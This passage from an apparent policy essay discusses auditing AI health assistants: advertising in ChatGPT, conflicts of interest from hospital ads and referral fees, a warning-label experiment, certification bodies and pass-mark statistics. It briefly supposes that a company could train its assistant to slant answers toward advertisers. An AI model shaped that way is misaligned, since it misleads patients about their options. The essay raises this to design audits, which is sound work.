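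Hospitals are already buying advertisements in ChatGPT. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that WebMD Ignite, a marketing company, has started a cardiology campaign for an academic medical centre. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* cites a count by SE Ranking, which sells advertisement tracking, that found advertisements on 29% of commercial healthcare questions in July. These were not necessarily personal health conversations, so the count doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rules.

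A hospital's payments to an assistant are the kind of funding that IPDAS 5.0 discourages, because the hospital has a stake in the patient's choice. Even if the answer is independent, a hospital's advertisement under a balanced comparison of surgery and physiotherapy means that the last thing the patient reads favors surgery, so the auditor should grade the whole screen, including the advertisement.

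Outsiders can partly test whether advertisements affect the answers. Users on the Free plan can turn advertisements off in exchange for lower limits, so an auditor could ask the same questions from accounts with and without them. Any consistent difference in the answers would be a reason to doubt that they are kept separate from advertising. But if a company trained its model to please advertisers, both sets of accounts would get the same slanted answers. The auditor would then have to compare the answers with the reference sheet and watch for changes after each update.

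Referral fees would create a stronger conflict, because the company would earn more when users followed the assistant's suggestions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called selling places in ChatGPT's rankings "catastrophic", but he saw transaction fees as different if they don't alter recommendations. An auditor should find out whether a company earns such fees on health services, since its advertising policy may not cover them.

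### Warnings about the assistant

Companies also warn users that AI can make mistakes. In a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults, Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller warnings help. About a quarter saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The others read cards that described particular risks, with examples, and some also read about how language models produce errors. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations with ChatGPT.

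| Rating from 1 to 5 | Usual disclaimer | Fuller warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in assistants for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to rely on them | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Trust fell moderately (0.45 standard deviations), and health-specific warnings lowered it further. The small difference in confidence could easily be due to chance. People who knew more about AI became more confident after the fuller warnings, while people who disliked analytical thinking became less confident.

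The experiment can't show whether people trusted assistants the right amount, because everyone read the same answers and nobody had to tell good ones from bad ones. As with funding disclosures, a warning that lowers trust in everything may put people off accurate information. An audit could supply more useful warnings, such as "In tests, this assistant left out physiotherapy in a quarter of its answers about knee pain", which gives the reader something to ask about.

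### Who could certify an assistant

An assistant would need a certificate that applied to a single version and lapsed when the company changed it, unlike Washington's, which lasts five years. Rerunning the questions would be quick, but somebody would have to keep the reference sheets current and check the graders.

Developers could certify themselves, but they would be judging their own products. Public institutes such as NICE and IQWiG can supply reliable medical figures but would need help with testing models. Basu describes a symposium on AI in healthcare that proposed labels disclosing the values built into a medical AI system. The symposium concluded that no existing organisation had the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics to run the labelling scheme.

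Basu's own results suggest that one label per assistant would not be enough. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. One case of each kind is weak evidence, but the difference is a good reason to report results by medical field.

A public institute could write the reference sheets, an independent laboratory could run the tests, and a government agency could publish the results. Developers could pay the agency a fee, but they shouldn't choose the laboratory, since a laboratory that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

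Developers would also need a reason to take part in audits. Washington's law rewards clinicians who use certified aids with patients, and US fair-balance rules bind companies that advertise drugs. Neither applies to an assistant's unpaid answer that someone reads at home. Hospitals and insurers could require audit results before they buy an assistant, as Washington can require certified aids in its contracts, but that would not reach people who use a free chatbot.

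An agency that wanted a pass mark could require the upper end of the interval to fall below a limit. With a 5% limit for mismatched framing and 200 independent answers, an assistant could pass with at most three mismatched answers. A developer whose assistant had four could ask for a larger test, which would give a narrower interval. The agency should still publish the rates, because a patient choosing between two certified assistants would want to know which leaves out fewer options.
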